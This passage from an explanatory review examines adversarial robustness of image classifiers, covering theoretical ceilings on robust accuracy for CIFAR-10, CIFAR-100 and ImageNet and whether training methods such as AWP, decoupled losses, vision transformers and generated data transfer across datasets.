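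For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the minimum error was zero at l2 budgets of 1 and 2, two and four times the usual budget. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranged from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. Two images conflict only when the budget exceeds half the distance between them, so a typical image has no conflict until the budget exceeds about 4.

These bounds depend on the images used to compute them. On a three-digit MNIST task with an l2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found a minimum error of 8.8% with 1,000 training images per class and 11.0% with the full training set. Adding images can create conflicts but not remove them, so a bound of zero on 50,000 images doesn't rule out a higher bound for all the images that could occur.

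Dai and colleagues plot the CIFAR-100 bound as a curve without giving figures. They report that, as on CIFAR-10, considering larger groups of conflicting images did not change the bound. At 8/255, two images conflict only if none of their corresponding pixel values differ by more than 16 levels, so the minimum error can be above zero only if CIFAR-100 contains near copies with different labels. Separate photographs of a maple and an oak would almost never conflict.

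The bounds also don't reflect which CIFAR-10 classes are hard to tell apart in practice. At a budget of 4, birds and deer had the highest minimum error of any pair of classes, followed by other pairs among birds, deer and frogs. But trained networks mostly confuse cats with dogs and automobiles with trucks. The pixel distances may reflect shared backgrounds more than similar objects.

The bounds do show that conflicts between the known images are not why current training fails. With three CIFAR-10 classes and 1,000 images of each, TRADES could not get the error much below 60% at a budget where the minimum possible error was close to zero and guessing would give 67%. When Dai and colleagues removed the training images that even the best possible classifier would sometimes get wrong, the error at a budget of 3 rose from 57% to 64%.

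### Ambiguous and incorrect labels

The distance argument treats every label as certain. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If the same picture could have either label, even the best classifier will sometimes be wrong. Its average error, called the Bayes error, is

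$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_k p(k \mid x)\big],$$

where $p(k\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $k$.

Requiring robustness makes this worse, because an image has to share its label with everything within the perturbation budget. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each image's label over its surroundings, and prove that the resulting distribution has a Bayes error at least as high as the original's. They also show that the unavoidable robust error is at least $\frac{K}{K-1}\beta$ for $K$ classes. The factor $\frac{K}{K-1}$ is 1.11 for ten classes and 1.01 for a hundred, so the bound depends much more on how ambiguous the images are than on the number of classes.

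"Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors" calculates that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10. This ceiling is probably too low, because the record model scores 74.97% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ceiling appears to be for a smaller budget, since the paper compares it with a certified score of 62.84%, which is much higher than certified training achieves at 8/255. But a larger budget can only lower the ceiling. The record model's score is not certified, so an undiscovered attack might still break some of its correct answers. An error in the estimated ceiling is more likely, because calculating it requires the probability of each class throughout a space of 3,072 dimensions. The paper's main theorem is also strict, counting an image as lost if there is any doubt about its label.

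Zhang and Sun did not test CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, where ambiguous labels are plausibly more common. An oak and a maple may be impossible to tell apart in a 32×32 CIFAR-100 image. An ImageNet photograph may show several objects, but only one class counts as correct. If a model gives two of those objects similar scores, an attacker needs only a small change to the image to reverse their order.

Clean accuracy limits how many failures incorrect labels can directly explain. The record CIFAR-100 model gets 17.6% of test images wrong without any attack, and attacks make it misclassify another 38.4%. Most of that second group must have labels that are predictable from the image, because the model predicted them. On ImageNet, the web-trained model gets 16.1% wrong without an attack, and attacks add only 12.9%. Incorrect labels could therefore account for up to about half of the remaining failures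 on ImageNet, but less than a third on CIFAR-100. Ambiguous labels could explain more, since an image can have a predictable label and still be easy to push towards a second plausible one.

### Attacks that change what an image shows

Researchers measure robust accuracy on the assumption that a change within the budget leaves an image's true class the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this assumption often fails on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

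They began with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. One of their formulas for the loss under attack is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. ($B$ and $E$ also depend on image quality.) As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only $E$ remains. Even with perfect generated images, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used.

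An extrapolation that long is unreliable, and the formula includes a floor on the loss by design. The simplest of the three methods fits a curve without a floor. At 10²⁵ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, below the floors of 0.55 and 0.56 that the other two methods give for the same generated images. The results therefore support continued slow progress better than they support any particular ceiling.

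The human study gives independent evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues' model correctly classified 73.71% of the attacked test images. Three members of their team then classified the 2,629 images it got wrong, and on average they got about 64% right. If people also got right every image that the model did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The three did clearly better on the original versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack caused many of their mistakes.

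An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, so people can still correctly classify most of the images that the network gets wrong.

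Three participants from one laboratory are too few to measure human accuracy precisely. The attack targeted the network, so changes designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further.

This result is consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. An altered image of a horse can look like a deer and still be far, in pixel values, from every photograph of a deer. A classifier could in principle give all such images their original labels and score 100%, but it would then disagree with people about what the images show. The ceiling of about 90% applies to classifiers that label images roughly as people do.

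Such a ceiling could be lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because turning an image of a boy into one of a girl should take a smaller change than turning a horse into a ship. Bartoldson and colleagues leave other datasets for future study, but they cite earlier work in which small changes to ImageNet photographs fooled people.

CIFAR-100's ceiling would have to be much lower than CIFAR-10's to explain the whole gap. The CIFAR-10 record is 83% of estimated human accuracy on attacked images. If the CIFAR-100 record were the same fraction of its own ceiling, that ceiling would be about 53%, meaning people would misclassify nearly half of the attacked images. The calculation is rough, but a ceiling that low seems implausible for a dataset on which a robust model already has 82% clean accuracy.

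The size of the gap at different budgets also suggests that its main cause is something other than attacks changing what an image shows. In the robust overfitting experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter, CIFAR-100 was between 28 and 29 points behind CIFAR-10 under both the l-infinity and the l2 attack. The l2 attacker can move an image less than a third as far and should rarely change what it shows, so the gap should have been smaller under that attack if such changes explained most of it.

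### Robust models and human judgement

A model that is far from human performance probably has room to improve, though how much is unknown. Reznik and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with images designed to make two robust classifiers disagree. For each pair of classifiers, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and searched for an input that made an image generator produce a picture that one classifier assigned to the first class and the other to the second. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images, with ten judgements per image.

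Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The average has to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches each person's choice. The figures therefore show only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

The results of 17 other robust models on the same images are a better test, because the researchers hadn't used those models to make the images. Their answers matched people's 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People could therefore classify the images fairly consistently, so unclear images can't explain all of the models' mistakes.

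This is only indirect evidence about the ImageNet ceiling. The pictures came from a generator and a search for disagreement, whereas the benchmark uses real photographs with changes of at most 4 levels. People also chose between two classes instead of 1,000. A model could match people on these pictures without resisting attacks, or the reverse.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found a related mismatch in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and changed it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a given class, then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. The images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 250 for the most robust ones, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. Most of the generated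 images still looked like noise to people, although a few from the most robust networks resembled a dog or a horse.

More robust ImageNet models also accepted a narrower range of images. The comparison with people is loose, because people would also recognise drawings and noisy pictures that no photograph collection contains. But the comparison suggests that even the best CIFAR-10 models are well short of what is possible, so the lower scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet don't necessarily mean that models are close to a ceiling on those datasets.

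## Whether methods that worked on CIFAR-10 also worked elsewhere

Most methods that raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also raised it on CIFAR-100, usually by about as much in log-odds. The main exception is the most recent method, training large vision transformers for thousands of epochs on generated images, which raised accuracy far more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. Few of these methods have been tried on ImageNet, where scores rose mostly because of better starting weights, newer architectures and longer training.

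### Seven matched comparisons

Ordinary adversarial training attacks the images. Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, also attacks the network's weights. If $\rho(w)$ is the adversarial training loss for weights $w$, AWP looks for

$$\min_w \max_v \; \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\| \ \text{ for every layer } l .$$

At each training step, AWP alters the images with PGD, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on those images. It computes the weight update at the shifted weights and then undoes the shift. AWP limits the shift in each layer to a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights.

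Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) aims to find weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that such networks lose less robustness between training images and test images. According to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. This overfitting lowers robust accuracy by similar amounts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so one would expect AWP to help on both.

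Cui, Tian and colleagues instead changed the loss function used in TRADES. TRADES compares a network's outputs for a clean and an attacked image using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The new "decoupled" loss splits this measure into two simpler terms and modifies them.

Two teams redesigned convolutional networks. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and concluded that deep, narrow ones are more robust than shallow, wide ones that need the same computation. Their RobustResNets also use a new building block. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) also favour deep, narrow networks, and recommend overlapping convolutions at the start of the network, smooth activation functions, and squeeze-and-excitation blocks,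 which let a network scale whole channels up or down depending on the image.

Two more comparisons use transformers. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained small and large versions of XCiT on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR. Wu and colleagues replaced WideResNet-70-16 with ViT-B/2, a transformer a third the size, and kept the 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs.

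*MixedNUTS* (2024) combines the predictions of an accurate ordinary classifier with those of a robust one, after a nonlinear adjustment to the scores. It involves no training and aims to recover clean accuracy while losing little robust accuracy.

The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, before and after each change. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. Most figures come from the papers or from the model tables of Croce and colleagues.

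| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Change in log-odds, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding AWP (rough baseline) | 51.97 → 56.17 | 25.47 → 28.86 | – | 0.17 / 0.17 / – |
| Decoupled loss, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31 → 67.73 | 38.77 → 39.18 | – | 0.02 / 0.02 / – |
| RobustResNet-A4 instead of WideResNet-70-16 | 52.80 → 56.29 | 26.12 → 29.00 | – | 0.14 / 0.14 / – |
| Design rules of Peng and colleagues | 65.02 → 66.33 | 37.77 → 38.73 | 42.00 → 48.94 | 0.06 / 0.04 / 0.28 |
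| XCiT-L12 instead of XCiT-S12 | 56.14 → 57.58 | 32.19 → 35.08 | 41.78 → 47.60 | 0.06 / 0.13 / 0.24 |
| ViT-B/2 instead of WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69 → 71.31 | 42.67 → 42.74 | – | 0.03 / 0.00 / – |
| *MixedNUTS* instead of a robust model alone | 70.69 → 69.71 | 42.66 → 41.80 | 59.56 → 58.50 | −0.05 / −0.04 / −0.04 |

AWP, the decoupled loss and the RobustResNets each improved robust accuracy by about as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, measured in log-odds. In percentage points, the gains on CIFAR-100 were the same or slightly smaller. The gains for AWP are approximate because the baseline is a slightly wider network that Huang and colleagues trained with plain TRADES.

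The larger XCiT raised robust accuracy more on the harder datasets, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on CIFAR-100 and 5.8 on ImageNet. Some of the ImageNet gain came from a stronger training attack, since XCiT-L12 reached only 43.8% when trained with one attack step, as the smaller model was. Wide residual networks did not show this pattern in the TRADES experiments of Huang and colleagues, where going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100.

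*MixedNUTS* lost about one point of robust accuracy on every dataset, but raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on ImageNet and 7.9 on CIFAR-100. The larger gain on CIFAR-100 fits Bunzel's finding that robust models lose the most clean accuracy there, which left more to recover.

A method's CIFAR-10 score is still only a rough guide to its CIFAR-100 score. Croce and colleagues list five models that score between 57.1% and 57.3% on CIFAR-10 and whose CIFAR-100 counterparts, with the same architectures, score between 28.9% and 34.2%. The lowest-scoring counterpart is a small ResNet-18 trained with generated images, and the highest is an XCiT pretrained on ImageNet.

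### When design findings seem to reverse

The design rules of Peng and colleagues raised robust accuracy five to seven times as much on ImageNet as on the CIFAR datasets, measured in log-odds. This is partly because they searched for the rules on ImageNet, and partly because the networks they started from were weaker there. On CIFAR, other teams had been tuning wide residual networks for years, so there was less room for improvement. The gain on CIFAR-10 also shrank as training improved. When trained with 50 million generated images, the redesigned WideResNet-70-16 scored 71.07%, 0.4 points more than the original.

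Some design choices appear to help on one dataset and hurt on another. When Huang and colleagues added a standard squeeze-and-excitation block to a CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy fell from 55.1% to 54.5%. When Peng and colleagues added one to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy under 10-step PGD rose by 2.1 points.

Much of this apparent difference between datasets may come from a setting of the block. The block squeezes its channels through a narrow layer, which was 16 times narrower in the CIFAR-10 experiment and 4 times narrower in the ImageNet experiment. Peng and colleagues then trained wide residual networks that narrowed the layer by factors from 2 to 64. Robustness fell as the factor rose, and the block became harmful only above 32. The setting doesn't fully reconcile the two papers, because they still disagree about a factor of 16.

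The evidence on activation functions is less settled. Earlier work on CIFAR favoured smooth functions whose shape the network learns. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues gained 3.5 points from SiLU, a smooth function with a fixed shape, and 3.2 and 1.6 points from two learnable versions. Huang and colleagues found that smooth functions mostly gave no benefit on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet with a basic training recipe, but that SiLU helped on CIFAR-10 with a more advanced one.

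The largest reversal is between convolutional networks and Swin transformers. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared them on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Both tests used AutoAttack at 8/255.

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.0% | 61.0% |
| Swin-Ti | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 51.3% | 62.0% |
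| Swin-S | 44.9% | 73.8% |

The transformers trailed the convolutional networks by 5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 but led them by 11 to 12 on Imagenette. Both datasets have ten classes, so the number of classes can't be the reason. Mo and colleagues gave the transformers an advantage by using a training recipe they had worked out for transformers and a default one for the convolutional networks. The transformers had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, whose photographs resemble Imagenette's much more than CIFAR's. On the full ImageNet, the lead was only 0.5 points, with 38.6% for a larger Swin and 38.1% for the best convolutional network on RobustBench at the time.

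In 2022, results on CIFAR-10 alone would have been reason to abandon transformers. Transformers now have the highest robust accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, but only when trained with generated images. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images alone and got 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training images were generated, accuracy reached 73.8%.

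### Total gains on the two CIFAR datasets

Single methods give small gains and are measured against different baselines. A comparison over a longer period starts with the WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained without extra data in 2020 and ends with the 2025 records of Wu and colleagues.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, no extra data | 57.14% | 30.03% |
| 2023, WideResNet-70-16 with generated data | 70.69% | 42.66% |
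| 2025, ViT-L/2 with generated data | 74.97% | 44.07% |
| Total gain in points | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Total gain in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| – from 2020 to 2023 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| – from 2023 to 2025 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Over the five years, robust accuracy rose about three quarters as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Until 2023, most of the progress came from generated images and longer training, and accuracy improved almost equally on the two datasets. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 2025 transformer, which added 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. Its gains are 3.9 and 1.4 points when measured against the earlier records that Wu and colleagues cite, which include Peng and colleagues' redesigned network on CIFAR-10.

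The CIFAR-100 model's shorter training explains part of this, but the pattern already appears at 2,000 epochs. There, ViT-B/2 beat WideResNet-70-16 by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.07 points, or seven images, on CIFAR-100. Both differences are small enough to be partly luck.

Tuning may be another part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues report their tests of training settings only for CIFAR-10. They chose strong label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than certain of the correct class, because it did no harm there. The tests don't measure whether it works equally well with a hundred classes. The TRADES penalty weight is a less likely cause, since varying it from 2 to 6 changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 points.

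The other large recent advance was tested only on CIFAR-10, as Wu and colleagues point out. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with a convolutional network slightly larger than WideResNet-70-16, 10,000 epochs and 300 million generated images of higher quality. They had not released these images when the transformer experiments took place. Better images might again help CIFAR-100 more than CIFAR-10, since the previous improvement in image generators, from DDPM to EDM, helped it about three times as much.

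### How ImageNet scores rose

The highest robust accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard rose from 38.14% in 2020 to 59.68% in 2023. Much of this gain did not come from larger networks. In 2020 the best ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters, scored 34.96%, and in 2023 Singh and colleagues reached 50.16% with a ConvNeXt-T that has 28.6 million parameters.

Debenedetti and colleagues made one of the first big steps. XCiT-S12 is more accurate than ResNet-50 with ordinary training, but when they adversarially trained it with the usual recipe for transformers, it scored only 28.7%, well below ResNet-50. They then changed the recipe one part at a time:

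1. Raising the perturbation budget gradually over the first 10 epochs brought robust accuracy to 29.4%.
2. Replacing heavy data augmentation with light augmentation brought it to 38.8%. Heavy augmentation here means blending two photographs, pasting part of one into another, erasing patches and applying random edits. Light augmentation means only cropping, flipping and small colour changes.
3. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tenfold brought it to 41.8%.

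They offer an explanation based on the training attack. ImageNet training uses few attack steps, so it matters how close a short attack comes to the worst case. With the usual recipe, a one-step attack on XCiT raised the loss much less than a 200-step attack did. The difference was much smaller with the new recipe, so the network trained on harder examples. If this is right, part of the ImageNet gain came from fixing a problem that is smaller in CIFAR training, which usually uses 10 steps.

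Singh and colleagues instead started adversarial training from networks already trained normally on ImageNet, and gave the networks a convolutional stem. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 as they added each part of the method.

| | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | ViT-S | ViT-S + ConvStem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
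| + weights from ordinary training | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Starting from ordinary weights added 4.5 to 9.9 points, even though those weights are not robust themselves. The extra training added 2 to 5 points. The convolutional stem mattered a lot for ViT-S and little for ConvNeXt-T under this attack, but in the basic setup it raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under l2 attacks, which the network had not trained against, from 28.9% to 40.2%. Training with a two-step attack instead of a one-step attack added only 1.1 points.

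Debenedetti and colleagues gained 9.4 points by removing heavy augmentation, whereas Singh and colleagues gained about 5 on ConvNeXt-T by adding it. The difference is probably due to the starting weights. Both teams found that a ConvNeXt with random starting weights fails to train under heavy augmentation. A network that can already recognise the photographs is able to train under it.

ImageNet results also differ from CIFAR-scale results on whether longer training helps. Mo and colleagues doubled training from 40 to 80 epochs on small datasets, found no benefit, and concluded that robust transformers don't need longer training. On ImageNet, however, every network in the table above improved with more epochs. Small datasets run out of new information sooner, and longer training also helps on CIFAR-10 once researchers add generated images.

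Other teams reached similar scores by training for longer or with larger networks. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained a ViT-B/16 from random weights for 300 epochs in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (2022), and Singh and colleagues list its score as 53.5%. Singh and colleagues' own ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem scored higher after 50 epochs, not counting the ordinary training beforehand. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports 59.56% for its largest network, a Swin-L.

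*MIMIR* holds the current leaderboard record. Its training begins with masked image modelling, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Any benefit from this is hard to see in the scores. *MIMIR*'s Swin-L barely beats the one from *A Comprehensive Study*, and its smaller Swin-B scores 0.26 points lower than that paper's Swin-B.

Little of this came from CIFAR research. AWP and the decoupled loss have no ImageNet entries on RobustBench. The best CIFAR recipes normally average a network's weights over the course of training, but Singh and colleagues saw little or no effect from this on ImageNet robustness.

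Neither Singh and colleagues nor Debenedetti and colleagues used generated images, the method that helped most on CIFAR, so their experiments don't show how much generated images would help on ImageNet. They may well help less than on CIFAR, because ImageNet has 26 times as many real photographs and 224×224 images take more compute to generate and to train on.

One experiment on CIFAR-10 also suggests that real photographs, when available, work better than generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10 alone and got 39.5% robust accuracy. Adding generated images raised this to 47.9%, and starting from a model trained on ImageNet instead raised it to 56.1%. The generated images came from an older generator, so a modern one would probably narrow the difference. The AdvXL results, which reached 71.0% on ImageNet with a billion web images, also support using real photographs.

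### From ImageNet to smaller datasets

The next table covers transfer in the other direction, showing whether an ImageNet model that has been made more robust remains more robust after researchers adapt it to another dataset. Each cell gives robust accuracy before and after the improvement to the ImageNet model. The budget is 8/255, except for the ImageNet figures in the first row, which use 4/255.

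| Improvement to the ImageNet model | ImageNet | Oxford Flowers | Caltech-101 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, light recipe instead of the usual one | 28.7 → 41.8 | 42.4 → 47.9 | 58.8 → 61.7 | 31.0 → 32.2 | 54.4 → 56.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem instead of XCiT-S12 | 25.0 → 29.6 | 47.9 → 50.9 | – | 32.2 → 32.3 | 56.1 → 56.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem instead of XCiT-L12 | 28.7 → 33.2 | – | – | 35.1 → 34.2 | 57.6 → 58.2 |

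Debenedetti and colleagues ran the comparison in the first row, and Singh and colleagues ran the other two. ImageNet gains carry over fairly well to Oxford Flowers, the fine-grained dataset called Flowers-102 above, but barely to CIFAR. In the last two rows, robust accuracy on the CIFAR datasets rose or fell by less than a point, although clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 4 to 5 points. One possible reason is that the networks' first layers had to be changed to accept 32×32 images, which may have removed part of what the networks had learned.

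After adaptation, XCiT-S12 has a robust accuracy of 61.7% on Caltech-101, which contains photographs of 101 kinds of object. That is higher than its 56.1% on CIFAR-10 and almost twice its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Like the earlier results on flowers and cars, this suggests that CIFAR-100 is unusual among datasets with about a hundred classes.

Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64×64 images, is the hardest of the smaller datasets. Huang and colleagues' networks scored only about 14% to 22% on it at 8/255, depending on their size and activation function. Those scores are from a 40-step attack that is weaker than AutoAttack.

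Training on generated images is the clearest case of a CIFAR-10 method that mostly failed to transfer. On CIFAR-10, a million generated images raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 by 9.0 points, or 0.37 in log-odds. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment by Wang, Pang and colleagues, a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet added just 1.8 points, or 0.11 in log-odds. The gain was large only when the generator was trained on all of ImageNet.

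These scores depend on the attacks used, but certified accuracy doesn't. In Leino and Fredrikson's top-1 results, Tiny-ImageNet had lower certified accuracy than CIFAR-100 but kept a larger share of its clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is therefore lower because its clean accuracy is lower, not because its correct answers are easier to attack. The comparison somewhat favours Tiny-ImageNet, because its images are larger and the same l2 budget allows less change per pixel value. Running the same method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet would be a better check on the main benchmarks.

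### Missing results

The comparisons above probably overstate how well methods transfer. Teams have little reason to publish a method's failure on CIFAR-100 if it works on CIFAR-10, and some may never test it on CIFAR-100.

RobustBench lets readers track hardly any technique for raising robust accuracy across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Croce and colleagues list downloadable l-infinity models for CIFAR-10 from 45 papers. Only 22 of those papers also have a CIFAR-100 model in the collection, 7 have an ImageNet model, and 4 have both. The four cover XCiT, *MixedNUTS*, MeanSparse and a method that filters the training data to save computation. *MixedNUTS* is designed to give up some robust accuracy, and better attacks erased the gains of MeanSparse.

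A missing entry isn't evidence that a method failed, though. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues have a CIFAR-100 model in the collection, but both papers report gains on that dataset. The computation required is a more ordinary reason to skip ImageNet, and Mo and colleagues say they used small datasets because adversarial training takes so long.

The dataset a method is tuned on also matters. Peng and colleagues and Debenedetti and colleagues developed their methods on ImageNet or part of it, and both saw their largest gains there. Wu and colleagues tuned theirs on CIFAR-10 and gained most on that dataset. Researchers nearly always use CIFAR-100 second, to test settings they have already chosen. This may explain some of CIFAR-100's lag, but the size of the effect is unknown because none of these teams tuned a method on CIFAR-100 and then tried it on CIFAR-10.
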